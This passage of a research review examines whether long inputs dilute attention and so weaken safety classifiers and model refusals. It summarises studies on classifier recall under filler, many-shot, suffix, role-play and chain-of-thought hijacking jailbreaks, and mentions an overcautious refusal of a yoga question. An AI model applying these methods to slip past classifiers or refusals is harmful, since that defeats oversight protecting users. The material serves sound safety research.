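The first row resembles Liu's result. Each figure rests on 200 questions, so a fall of two points could easily be chance. The other rows show that even neutral text can lower accuracy substantially. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts, and the larger Llama lost 16.5 points on them even when the filler was one repeated sentence. If the model had to find two facts, and its reliability fell as little for each as it did on Natural Questions, it would have lost only about four points, so the filler seems to impair something other than finding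 the facts.

Random passages did more harm than the repeated sentence, although most of them were unrelated to the question. One explanation is that longer filler contains more passages that happen to compete with the relevant text, and *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats the highest-scoring distractors as the main threat. But not every decline was gradual. Qwen still scored 70.0% with 64,000 tokens of random passages, and most of its loss came in the final doubling of length.

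Hard distractors lowered accuracy sharply even when they made up a small share of the filler. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0% on Natural Questions when all the filler was the repeated sentence. Replacing a tenth of the filler with on-topic passages cut the score to 72.5%, and replacing all of it cut the score to 62.0%. Gao and colleagues examined the retrieval heads, about 1% to 2% of all attention heads, and estimated that a token in an on-topic passage receives about 340 times as much attention weight there as a token in the repeated sentence. On-topic passages that make up a tenth of the filler would therefore receive about 97% of the attention weight that goes to filler, so adding more could increase their share only slightly.

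Competing text does not explain all of the loss. In one series of tests, the researchers kept about 26,000 tokens of on-topic passages in the context and removed only random ones. Until the context was down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose about as much as when they removed on-topic passages instead. In their full results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.0% on HotpotQA with about 26,000 tokens of on-topic text among 100,000 tokens of random passages, and 58.0% in a 32,000-token context filled entirely with on-topic text. The model did better with slightly more competing text because the context was much shorter.

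This evidence suggests that, in ordinary question answering, text that resembles or contradicts the answer does far more harm per token than neutral text, though large amounts of neutral text also do harm, mainly to small models and on questions that take several steps. It is less clear how much of either effect is due to attention. When Gao and colleagues sharpened attention by lowering the softmax temperature, accuracy fell at every mix of distractors, but that may only mean that a model can't easily adapt to a temperature it wasn't trained with.

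### When the task grows with the context

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapts 15 office and data tasks for agents, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails. The instructions stay the same while the material grows, so that reading all of it takes between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. Each model attempted 75 versions at each size.

Every model completed far fewer tasks as the size increased. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks at the smallest size, 65.3% at 64,000 tokens and 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 64.0% to 17.3%. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

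The agents made several kinds of errors. One agent ignored an instruction to keep the column names in an existing file. Another correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. A third fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that met its criteria and stopped.

In the third error, the agent never read the other products, so neither dilution nor competition was the cause. This was part of a pattern in which the number of tool calls levelled off above 96,000 tokens in most models, even though there was more and more to read. Deletion also played a part, because the test software dropped the oldest text when a run outgrew the model's context window (200,000 tokens for Claude).

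A larger environment also gives the agent more work. Scoring is all or nothing, so an agent that handled each exam correctly 99% of the time would get about 90% of ten-exam timetables right but only 37% of hundred-exam ones, even if its context had no effect. LOCA-bench is therefore good evidence that agents become less reliable on larger tasks, but weak evidence about the cause.

Zeng and colleagues also let agents write code that called the tools and returned only a final result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3% and that of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, from 10.7% to 24.0%. Less text reached the context, which may explain part of the gain. But the code could also page through a whole catalogue automatically, which would have helped an agent regardless of how well it handled long contexts.

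## Do longer inputs weaken refusals and safety classifiers?

When a model gives a wrong answer to a long input, it is hard to tell whether it missed a fact, misread the question or reasoned badly. Safety classifiers offer a cleaner test of dilution because they only have to label text safe or unsafe. Their results mostly fit the dilution account, but results for refusals are mixed.

### A harmful passage in a long text

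Chen and colleagues built the LongGuard benchmark from safe and unsafe texts in 17 existing test sets, including both user requests and model answers. They surrounded each text with Wikipedia passages until the whole reached a set length, from 256 to 32,768 words. They had already discarded any passage that one of their screening classifiers flagged as unsafe, so the filler should be neutral and the correct verdict should be the same at every length.

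Their main measure is unsafe recall, the share of unsafe items that a classifier labels unsafe. They tested 15 configurations of open classifiers, counting the strict and loose settings of a model separately. Unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, and more than half of that loss came within the first 4,000 words. The table gives unsafe recall in percent for five of the configurations.

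| Classifier | 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

Recall on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points on average, so most classifiers shifted towards labelling texts "safe" rather than becoming erratic. The type of filler made some difference but did not change the overall pattern. Six classifiers lost 33 to 41 points when the filler was program code, real chat conversations or Chinese text.

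WildGuard's score collapsed partly because about 40% of its outputs at the longest length contained no readable verdict, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Three other configurations had the same problem to some degree, but in the remaining 11 it affected fewer than 0.3% of outputs, so it cannot explain the average loss.

### Share of the text or length of the text?

Chen and colleagues separated proportional dilution from the effect of length by making a second set of inputs, in which copies of the harmful passage fill the whole text. As inputs grew longer, average unsafe recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% when the harmful passage was surrounded by neutral filler, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% when it was repeated throughout. They conclude that dilution causes most of the loss and length a smaller part.

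This is the best evidence so far that dilution affects safety, but repeating the harmful passage does more than increase the harmful share of the input. A 100-word passage fits into the longest input more than 300 times, and the classifier needs to detect only one copy, so repetition also removes the need to find a single passage in a long text.

It also puts copies at the start and end of the input, which avoids the "lost in the middle" effect. When Chen and colleagues moved a single harmful request around in the same amount of filler, unsafe recall was 7 points higher at the two ends than in the middle at 250 words, and 31 points higher at 16,000 words. The request's share of the text was the same in every position, so proportional dilution does not explain this gap.

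Finally, the filler may count as evidence of safety. A classifier that assesses a text as a whole might detect one harmful paragraph among pages of encyclopaedia articles and still rate the text as mostly harmless. Repetition also removes this harmless material, so the comparison can't show whether the classifier missed the harmful paragraph or detected it but gave more weight to the filler.

### What happens inside the classifiers

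Chen and colleagues then measured, in six of the classifiers, how much attention the last token before the verdict gave to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads. From the shortest inputs to the longest, which were 128 times longer, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1. Attention to the passage was therefore diluted, but far less than it would have been if all tokens had received equal weight.

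The researchers also compared the scores, or logits, that each classifier gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe" (or their equivalents). As neutral filler grew, "unsafe" outscored "safe" by less in all six classifiers, and in several "safe" often scored higher. When the harmful text was repeated instead, attention to it rose and the gap did not shrink systematically, so these measurements don't explain the 18-point loss under repetition. That loss may come mainly from configurations that the researchers did not examine internally.

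If the strong hypothesis is right, attention share should predict failure better than length does. Chen and colleagues found that attention share still tracked the verdicts after they removed the effect of length. Across 48 combinations of classifier and length, attention share had a correlation of 0.56 with unsafe recall and 0.65 with the lead of "unsafe", and that lead had a correlation of 0.83 with recall. But the 48 points come from only six classifiers, so differences between the classifiers could produce some of these correlations. The researchers describe the pattern as consistent with a causal chain rather than proof of one.

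The 5% of attention heads that attended most to the harmful passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. At 32,000 words, heads that consistently favoured the passage over the filler still gave it 3% to 15% of their attention, although it made up a tiny part of the text. The heads rank in much the same order in the general-purpose models from which developers made these classifiers. Training those models as classifiers mostly strengthened existing heads, which makes it more plausible that a chat model and its classifier could fail on the same inputs.

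### Restoring attention to the harmful passage

To test whether lost attention causes the errors, Chen and colleagues also changed which parts of 8,000- to 32,000-word inputs the classifiers could see. When they hid everything except the harmful passage and the classifier's own instructions, unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. As a control, they hid the harmful passage and showed the classifiers an equal amount of random filler, and recall fell to 24.0%. They infer that the harmful text matters and that shortening the input does not help by itself.

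However, the control is weak, since a classifier can hardly detect a passage that is hidden from it. The 24.0% shows that the classifiers often returned "unsafe" even with no harmful passage visible, so some of the original 47.8% may have been correct by chance. Hiding the filler also removes both its attention weight and any impression of harmlessness it gave, so the result doesn't show whether the classifiers had missed the harmful passage or had detected it but the filler outweighed it.

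The second intervention was more precise. In the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured harmful passages, the researchers multiplied the attention weight on the passage and left every word of the input in place. Multiplying it by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall. This is causal evidence for the strong hypothesis, because more attention to the cue brought back some safe behaviour. (The method requires knowing where the harm is, so the study's practical remedies instead sharpen these heads or split the input into chunks.)

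The gain is small, though. The eightfold boost was larger than the average loss of attention, but it recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler recovered. This may be because the intervention changed only the final token's attention, and earlier tokens may already have mixed information from the harmful passage with information from the surrounding text. The loss may also lie in attention heads that the intervention did not change, or attention share may account for only a minor part of the failure.

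GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 14.8 points, so a long input does not necessarily halve a classifier's recall. Chen and colleagues do not explain why it lost so little. It reasons in writing before its verdict, but so do GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, which lost 44 and 63 points. The attention measurements did not include GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, so it may keep more attention on harmful passages than other classifiers do, or it may need less attention to detect them.

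### A single document can change the verdict

Some classifiers change their verdicts on inputs much shorter than 32,000 words. Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they fetch documents and add them to a question before answering it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia documents. Adding the documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct "unsafe" into "safe". Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of requests.

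Adding one document caused most of the changes, and increasing the number to ten added few more. She and her colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. But one document is enough to make a short request a small part of the input. If the classifier's softmax attention gives the request little extra weight, most of the drop in the request's share of attention will come from that first document. The result is therefore compatible with dilution.

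The two studies' results differ sharply even though both used Llama Guard 3 and Wikipedia text. In LongGuard, the classifier's recall fell from 66% to 26% as inputs grew to 4,000 words. In the study of retrieved documents, adding more documents changed few additional verdicts. One possible reason is that She and colleagues combined the documents and the request in a standard template, which may help a classifier find the request. LongGuard places the harmful text among the filler without such a template.

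### Dilution without attention heads

Any classifier that averages over its input can suffer from dilution. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes another model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Developers like probes because they take very little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did poorly on long inputs.

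A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose it gives 4 to each token of a harmful passage and −1 to each harmless token, and raises an alarm if the average is above zero. A 100-token harmful passage then triggers the alarm only if fewer than 400 harmless tokens surround it. Kramár and colleagues replace the average with the highest score, which in this example stays at 4 however much harmless text there is.

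Probes failed in different directions. One type, which weights tokens by softmax much as an attention head does, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Using the highest token score could in principle have a similar weakness, because a longer text gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. Kramár and colleagues found that probes needed both varied training data and a better design to generalise broadly.

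### Agents that refuse more, less or the same

A long context can weaken both a chat model or agent's willingness to refuse a harmful request and its ability to carry the request out. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured both in *When Refusals Fail*, using the AgentHarm benchmark. AgentHarm asks agents to perform harmful tasks, such as fraud or disinformation, with simulated tools, and includes harmless versions of the same tasks. The researchers chose the easiest form of each task, with detailed instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler.

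With random tokens as filler, the four models behaved quite differently:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the filler grew. The abstract of the study gives a final rate of about 10%, while its main text says that the rate halved.
- GPT-5 refused nearly everything at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle.
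- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens, then more as the input neared its limit.

The results do not support the weak hypothesis's prediction that all four models should become less safe. Fewer refusals also did not necessarily mean more harm. Grok's performance on harmful tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and by 200,000 tokens it could not do the harmless tasks either. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to a third, but its score on harmless ones also halved, from 80% to 40%. Only DeepSeek scored higher on harmful tasks as its refusals fell, and the increase was small.

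Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model might decline the whole task because it cannot make sense of 200,000 random tokens. They also could not rule out that the companies providing access to the models applied their own safety filters.

The position of the filler mattered here too. In GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, random text after the task reduced performance faster than the same amount before it. The filler took up the same share of the context in both cases, so the distance between the instructions and the agent's next step probably contributed to the decline.

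### Harmful requests about long documents

Two larger studies reach very different conclusions about chat models. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with documents on the same subjects, averaging 5,424 words. It tested 16 models, mostly from 2024, with and without the documents. Every model gave fewer safe answers with the documents. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% safe answers to 77.7%, GPT-4o from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 13.4%.

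The scoring rule makes these falls look larger than they are. With a document, each model answered twice, once with the instruction at the start and once with it at the end, and the case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. If GPT-4o gave safe answers 64% of the time in each order, and the two answers were independent, it would score about 40% under this rule. Its real decline might therefore be closer to 10 points than to 33. The same calculation for Llama gives about 37% in each order, which is still a large decline.

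The effect of length also depended on the model. In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues varied the amount of text but always kept the passages most relevant to the risk. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text got longer. GPT-4o's safety had already dropped sharply at 500 words and barely changed from there to more than 8,000 words, a pattern that is hard to attribute to length.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models on 100 harmful requests. When a request appeared in plain words, the models responded safely in 100% of cases without filler, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. At the longest length, 14 of the 15 models scored at least 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

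Like LongGuard, this test puts one harmful text among a lot of unrelated material. Yet the chat models lost 5 points on average, while the classifiers lost 50. The chat models are generally more capable, and their test used blatant requests, which are easier to recognise than some of the material in LongGuard. The scoring was also more lenient. An answer counted as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful aim, so a model that was only confused by the long text would have counted as safe.

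The models did much worse when the context implied the harmful aim without stating it. Averaged over three versions of this test, they were safe in 55% of cases without filler and 42% with 64,000 tokens. Length therefore lowered the safe rate by 13 points, far less than the 45 points lost when the aim was implicit. Length again affected the models differently, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 becoming less safe in longer contexts and Qwen3-Next becoming safer in two of the three versions.

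Fu and colleagues argue that these models usually understand the harmful aim but do not reliably refuse it. The models could work out equally indirect harmless aims with high accuracy. In GPT-oss-120b, the position of the relevant text made little difference to safety. If the model had been failing to find the text, safety should have dropped at some positions. More reasoning before answering also helped. With 64,000 tokens of filler, GPT-oss-120b was safe in 12% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest.

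These results show that a harmful aim can shape a model's answer without triggering a refusal, which must be possible if dilution explains jailbreaks. They do not show that dilution is the cause. The model may never have learned to refuse aims it has to infer, and the high failure rate without any filler supports this explanation.

### When the added text sets an example

Added text can also weaken refusals by giving the model something to imitate. In 2024, Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, in which the context contains many example exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests. The researchers tested up to 256 examples. With only a few, Claude 2.0 usually refused the final request, but beyond a certain number, harmful answers became increasingly common.

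The researchers measured how improbable the model found a harmful answer, using negative log-likelihood, which followed a power law in the number of examples, n. This means it was proportional to n^(−a), where a is a positive constant, so each doubling of n reduced it by the same percentage. With a = 0.3, for example, each doubling reduces it by 19%, whether n rises from 4 to 8 or from 128 to 256.

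Anthropic's explanation is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. Performance on harmless tasks improved with the number of examples, following the same kind of power law. Larger models, which tend to be better at in-context learning, often needed fewer examples before they gave harmful answers. Dilution would not obviously produce either result, because it involves losing information rather than learning a pattern.

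The power law is weaker evidence for in-context learning than the shared pattern with harmless tasks and the effect of model size. A cue's share of attention also follows a power law, roughly 1/n, once filler greatly outweighs it. Adding examples dilutes the final request as well as teaching the model to comply, so both processes could contribute.

After further training to refuse such inputs, the model needed more examples before it complied, but it still gave harmful answers when the input contained enough of them. Classifying and modifying inputs before the model read them worked better. In one case, this cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model complies) from 61% to 2%.

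A long conversation can supply such examples from the model's own answers. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models initially refused nearly all harmful requests, but by the eleventh turn with a persistent user, only about 45% of their answers were safe. The answers did not become safer again later in the conversations, even though more of the user's messages looked safe. The models' earlier unsafe answers were still in the context and may have influenced later ones. But a message that looks safe on its own can still pursue a harmful aim, so the study does not show that the accumulated text was the only cause.

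### When the content of the filler seems not to matter

Imitation of harmful examples does not seem to fully explain why many-shot attacks work. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with 50 harmful requests and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Attack success depended more on the length of the context than on the number of examples in it. Harmless examples often worked as well as harmful ones, and in some Llama models they worked better. Even meaningless placeholder text could make an attack succeed.

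In the research on refusals, this is the strongest support for the weak hypothesis, but the tests of different kinds of text also included an instruction that pushed the model to comply. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was near its maximum length. Random text therefore seems to have strengthened an existing pressure to comply, rather than overcoming refusals by itself.

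Attack success also did not rise steadily with length. It usually peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens of examples, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. In the simple softmax formula, the request's share of attention falls steadily as the input grows, so dilution of the request alone would not produce this pattern. The filler also dilutes the instruction meant to make the model comply, and the balance between the request and that instruction might change with length, but Kim and colleagues did not measure attention.

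They also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. In that version, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. The later version was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training the Llama 3.1 models to resist many-shot jailbreaking. That training may have made harmful examples a warning sign, so the results from the later version could understate how much the examples' content matters.

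Lu and colleagues found, by contrast, that unrelated filler generally weakened safety much less than text related to the request. The difference was large in GPT-4o and smaller in the Llama models. Related text resembles the cue and could draw attention away from it, which would support competition over dilution. But a related document can also supply material for a harmful answer or make a request look like routine work on a text.

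Related text sometimes has the opposite effect. In LongGuard, unsafe recall was about 2 to 4 points higher with filler on the same subject than with random filler, perhaps because the subject kept the risk prominent. Fu and colleagues found a much larger benefit in GPT-oss-120b when the harmful aim was only implied. The model was safe in 72% of cases with 64,000 tokens of related background, compared with 40% with the same amount of unrelated prose. Because related text can either compete with a safety cue or reinforce it, similarity alone does not predict whether the text will make a model more or less safe.

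## Does attention leave the harmful request when a jailbreak succeeds?

If the strong hypothesis is right, a harmful request should get a smaller share of attention when a jailbreak succeeds than when it fails. Several groups have measured this on open models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters and usually found that it does. In the best-controlled experiments, however, the share falls even though the added text stays the same length, which suggests competition rather than dilution.

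### Less attention at the same length

Pu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feint and Attack*, compared five kinds of jailbreak on two Llama 2 models. They averaged the attention weight on each prompt's verbs and nouns, which they treated as its sensitive words. On one model, this average fell from 0.0096 for the least successful attack (28% success) to 0.0053 for the most successful (72%). Among the three attacks in between, lower attention also went with higher success. But the attacks presumably also differ in length and wording, and either difference could produce this pattern.

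Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, removed much of this uncertainty. For each attention head, they added up the weight that the harmful request receives just before the model writes its first word. They did this once with the request alone and once with the jailbreak text around it, then divided one by the other:

`attention rate = request's share with the added text / request's share without it`

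A rate of 1 means the request's share of attention did not change with the added text, while a rate of 0.3 means it fell to 30% of its original value.

Their main experiment used 100 harmful requests and four open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The added text was a string of 60 tokens, which a program revised over 2,000 steps to make the model comply. On Gemma, the median attention rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start to 0.3 at the end. It also dropped significantly on the other three models.

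The string was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length cannot explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. At most, length could explain the earlier drop from 1 to 0.8, when the string was added to the request. The larger drop came from changing the tokens themselves, so it was an effect of competition.

Hu and colleagues then studied three kinds of attack: the optimised strings, prompts with text on both sides of the request, and sets of eight example dialogues, a small version of many-shot jailbreaking. In finished jailbreaks, they replaced between an eighth and all of the added tokens with the letter "x", which should keep the length about the same. When they kept more of the added text, the attention rate fell and the attack success rate rose.

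This does not prove that the lost attention caused the jailbreaks. Replacing half the words of a prompt also destroys much of its meaning, so the jailbreak might fail because the model can no longer follow it. Attention to the request would then recover as success fell, without one causing the other. Two existing defences that alter parts of the input also raised the attention rate as they blocked more attacks, but the same doubt applies to them. Hu and colleagues nevertheless designed a defence, Attention Sharpening, to counter the lost attention.

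### How researchers measure refusal inside a model

The median attention rate covers every head, and most heads probably have little to do with refusal. To find the ones that matter, researchers need a measure of refusal they can take before the model answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides one.

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation, which every layer updates. Arditi and colleagues gave a model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the instruction and the answer. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gave a direction in the space of possible activations. Each layer and token position gave a different direction, so they used further instructions to select the one that controlled refusal best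 while changing other behaviour least.

To measure the refusal signal for a new prompt, researchers scale the direction to length one, multiply the prompt's activation by it entry by entry, and add up the products. A high total means the activation resembles those of harmful requests that the model refuses.

The direction also controls refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed it from the activations of 13 open chat models, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

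Later research suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work that separated a model's representation of harm from its refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after its refusal signal has weakened.

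Arditi and colleagues also linked the refusal signal to attention in the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with a jailbreak suffix, and with random text of the same length. The signal stayed high with the random text, but the jailbreak suffix lowered it to about the level seen with harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal also attended less to the request with the suffix than with the random text. Both additions made the request an equally small part of the prompt, so dilution does not explain the difference. They tested only one model and one suffix.

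### Blocking attention to the added text

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) changed attention directly. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, that all used machine-generated suffixes. They left each suffix in the prompt but blocked the last few tokens before the answer from attending to it. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed. Even when the researchers began the model's answer with text agreeing to the request, blocking attention stopped more than 60% of jailbreaks for most suffixes.

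In the reverse test, they took failed jailbreak attempts and replaced what attention delivered to those last few tokens with what it had delivered in a successful jailbreak for the same request. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded.

These results show that the jailbreaks depend on attention to the suffix, but they don't establish that the jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the request. Blocking attention to the suffix shifts that attention weight to the rest of the prompt, including the request, and also cuts off any information the suffix supplied. Either change could have restored the refusal.

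Ben-Tov and colleagues also estimated how much each passage contributed to the last token before the answer. A passage's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the information it carries. The machine-generated suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other additions, including random words, unrelated facts and a handcrafted jailbreak, and they greatly reduced the request's contribution. Suffixes that contributed more tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. Since the handcrafted jailbreak had a much weaker effect, such an extreme shift may occur only with suffixes optimised by a program, and jailbreaks in ordinary language may rely more on other processes.

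### Long reasoning and "refusal dilution"

These suffixes are all short, whereas reasoning models add far more text themselves, often writing thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that this working can weaken refusals, an effect they call "refusal dilution". In their attack, a model reasons at length about a harmless puzzle before it answers a harmful request. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on four commercial models.

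The researchers first tested s1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests. The model complied with 27% of requests when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned naturally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. This test had no puzzle, so the extra reasoning was presumably about the harmful request itself rather than neutral filler. The model may have worked out much of a harmful answer by the time it finished reasoning. The prompt for longer reasoning could also have made it more willing to comply.

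A second experiment came closer to testing dilution. Zhao and colleagues found a refusal direction in Qwen3-14B and checked that it affected refusal. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then measured the refusal signal after 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about a harmless puzzle. They varied the length by cutting text from the middle, so the end of the reasoning stayed the same.

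In the later layers, the signal for harmful requests weakened as the reasoning grew longer, while the signal for harmless requests changed little. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend less clearly between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. These results fit the dilution account. However, the researchers measured the signal at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model considered the request. The signal might have recovered after that, so a weaker signal at that point does not necessarily mean the model would have complied.

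### A ratio that uniform dilution cannot change

For each attention head, Zhao and colleagues divided the attention on the harmful request by the attention on the puzzle in the same prompt. Neither passage changed as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, but the average ratio fell by about 17%, from 0.190 to 0.158.

Uniform dilution could not have caused this. If the softmax terms add up to A for the request, B for the puzzle and Z for the whole context, then

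`(A / Z) / (B / Z) = A / B`

Extra reasoning increases the softmax normalizer Z, but Z cancels out of the ratio between attention to the request and attention to the puzzle. Suppose a head gives 2% of its attention to the request and 10% to the puzzle. If added text halves both shares, to 1% and 5%, the ratio is still 0.2.

The ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle can fall only if the attention scores change in the puzzle's favour. The prompt comes before the reasoning, so its keys are the same however long the reasoning is. The query at the end of the reasoning does change, and so does the distance back to the prompt, which also affects scores in most models. Either way, attention shifted from the request towards the puzzle instead of thinning out evenly. "Refusal dilution" is therefore a misleading name for this part of the result, which is closer to competition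 between the request and the puzzle.

The cancellation also means that the ratio can't detect uniform dilution. The request may also have lost a lot of attention to the reasoning, which received most of the attention in the researchers' maps of ten jailbreaks. But those maps don't separate the effects of length and content. The ratio also covers only the first 4,000 tokens, while the refusal signal kept weakening far beyond that.

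### What switching off heads can show

Zhao and colleagues next looked for the attention heads in which the ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew. They say they selected 60 in layers 15 to 35, but their charts show the effect of switching off six at a time. Switching off selected heads weakened the refusal signal more than switching off the same number of random heads. Selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

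This is good evidence that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal, but it does not show that the jailbreaks succeeded because these heads attended less to the request. Switching off a head removes everything it contributes, while in a jailbreak the head still works and only part of its attention moves. The researchers also measured the effect on the refusal signal rather than on actual refusals.

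A more direct test would keep the long reasoning in place, restore these heads' earlier level of attention to the request, and count how many refusals come back. Chen and colleagues did something similar with safety classifiers, and the gain was small.

### Does more reasoning make models less safe?

If longer reasoning weakens refusals, the attack should work better when a model reasons more. Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-5-mini, using 50 requests at each of three settings for reasoning effort. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. Success did not consistently rise or fall with effort, and the largest gap is four requests, which could easily be chance. The researchers also note that the setting may not directly control how much the model writes.

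Other evidence suggests that reasoning can make models safer. Zhao and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this. In Fu and colleagues' 2026 tests of implied harmful aims, GPT-oss-120b became much safer with more reasoning.

The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. Extra reasoning can help a model recognize a hidden harmful aim, but not if the reasoning is about a puzzle. This doesn't explain why s1-32B complied more often even without a puzzle. Training may explain that case, since a model that has learned to consider safety while it reasons benefits more from reasoning longer.

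Harmful content can also move from the prompt into the reasoning. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, examined 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B, of which 42 succeeded. They measured the share of the answer's attention to the prompt that fell on harmful words, and the equivalent share for the reasoning. In successful attempts, the prompt share tended to be lower and the reasoning share higher. In one pair of examples, the failed attempt had shares of 4.3% for the prompt and 0.7% for the reasoning, while the successful one had 2.7% and 6.8%.

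The result for the prompt agrees with the earlier studies. The result for the reasoning shows how a request can lose attention and still shape the answer. The model can draw on its restatement of the harmful aim in the reasoning. But these measurements come from the answer, after the model has begun to refuse or comply. An answer that provides harmful help will draw on harmful words in the reasoning, so the pattern could be a consequence of the jailbreak rather than its cause. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring attention before the first word of the answer.

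### Where the refusal signal weakens

A jailbreak could work because the model fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but does not act on it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, using role-play prompts that leave the harmful request visible. Across four open models and two sets of requests, the average refusal rate was between 41% and 99% without role-play and at most 10.4% with it.

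The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests shows how strongly a model distinguishes the two. The researchers then measured how much of this difference remained under role-play, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The table gives the results for the later layers of three models.

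| Where the researchers measured | Role-play overturned the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | – |
| At the tokens that introduce the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

When a jailbreak succeeded, the models still represented most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests at the request itself, but little of it where the answer began. The role-play prompts also lacked the system message that most of the models otherwise had. The missing message is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

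Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing difference back to the tokens that introduce the answer. In the best settings, this restored refusal for every request. However, they tested the difference on the same requests they had used to calculate it. In later tests on new requests, similar changes also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Part of the effect may therefore come from making the models more likely to refuse any request.

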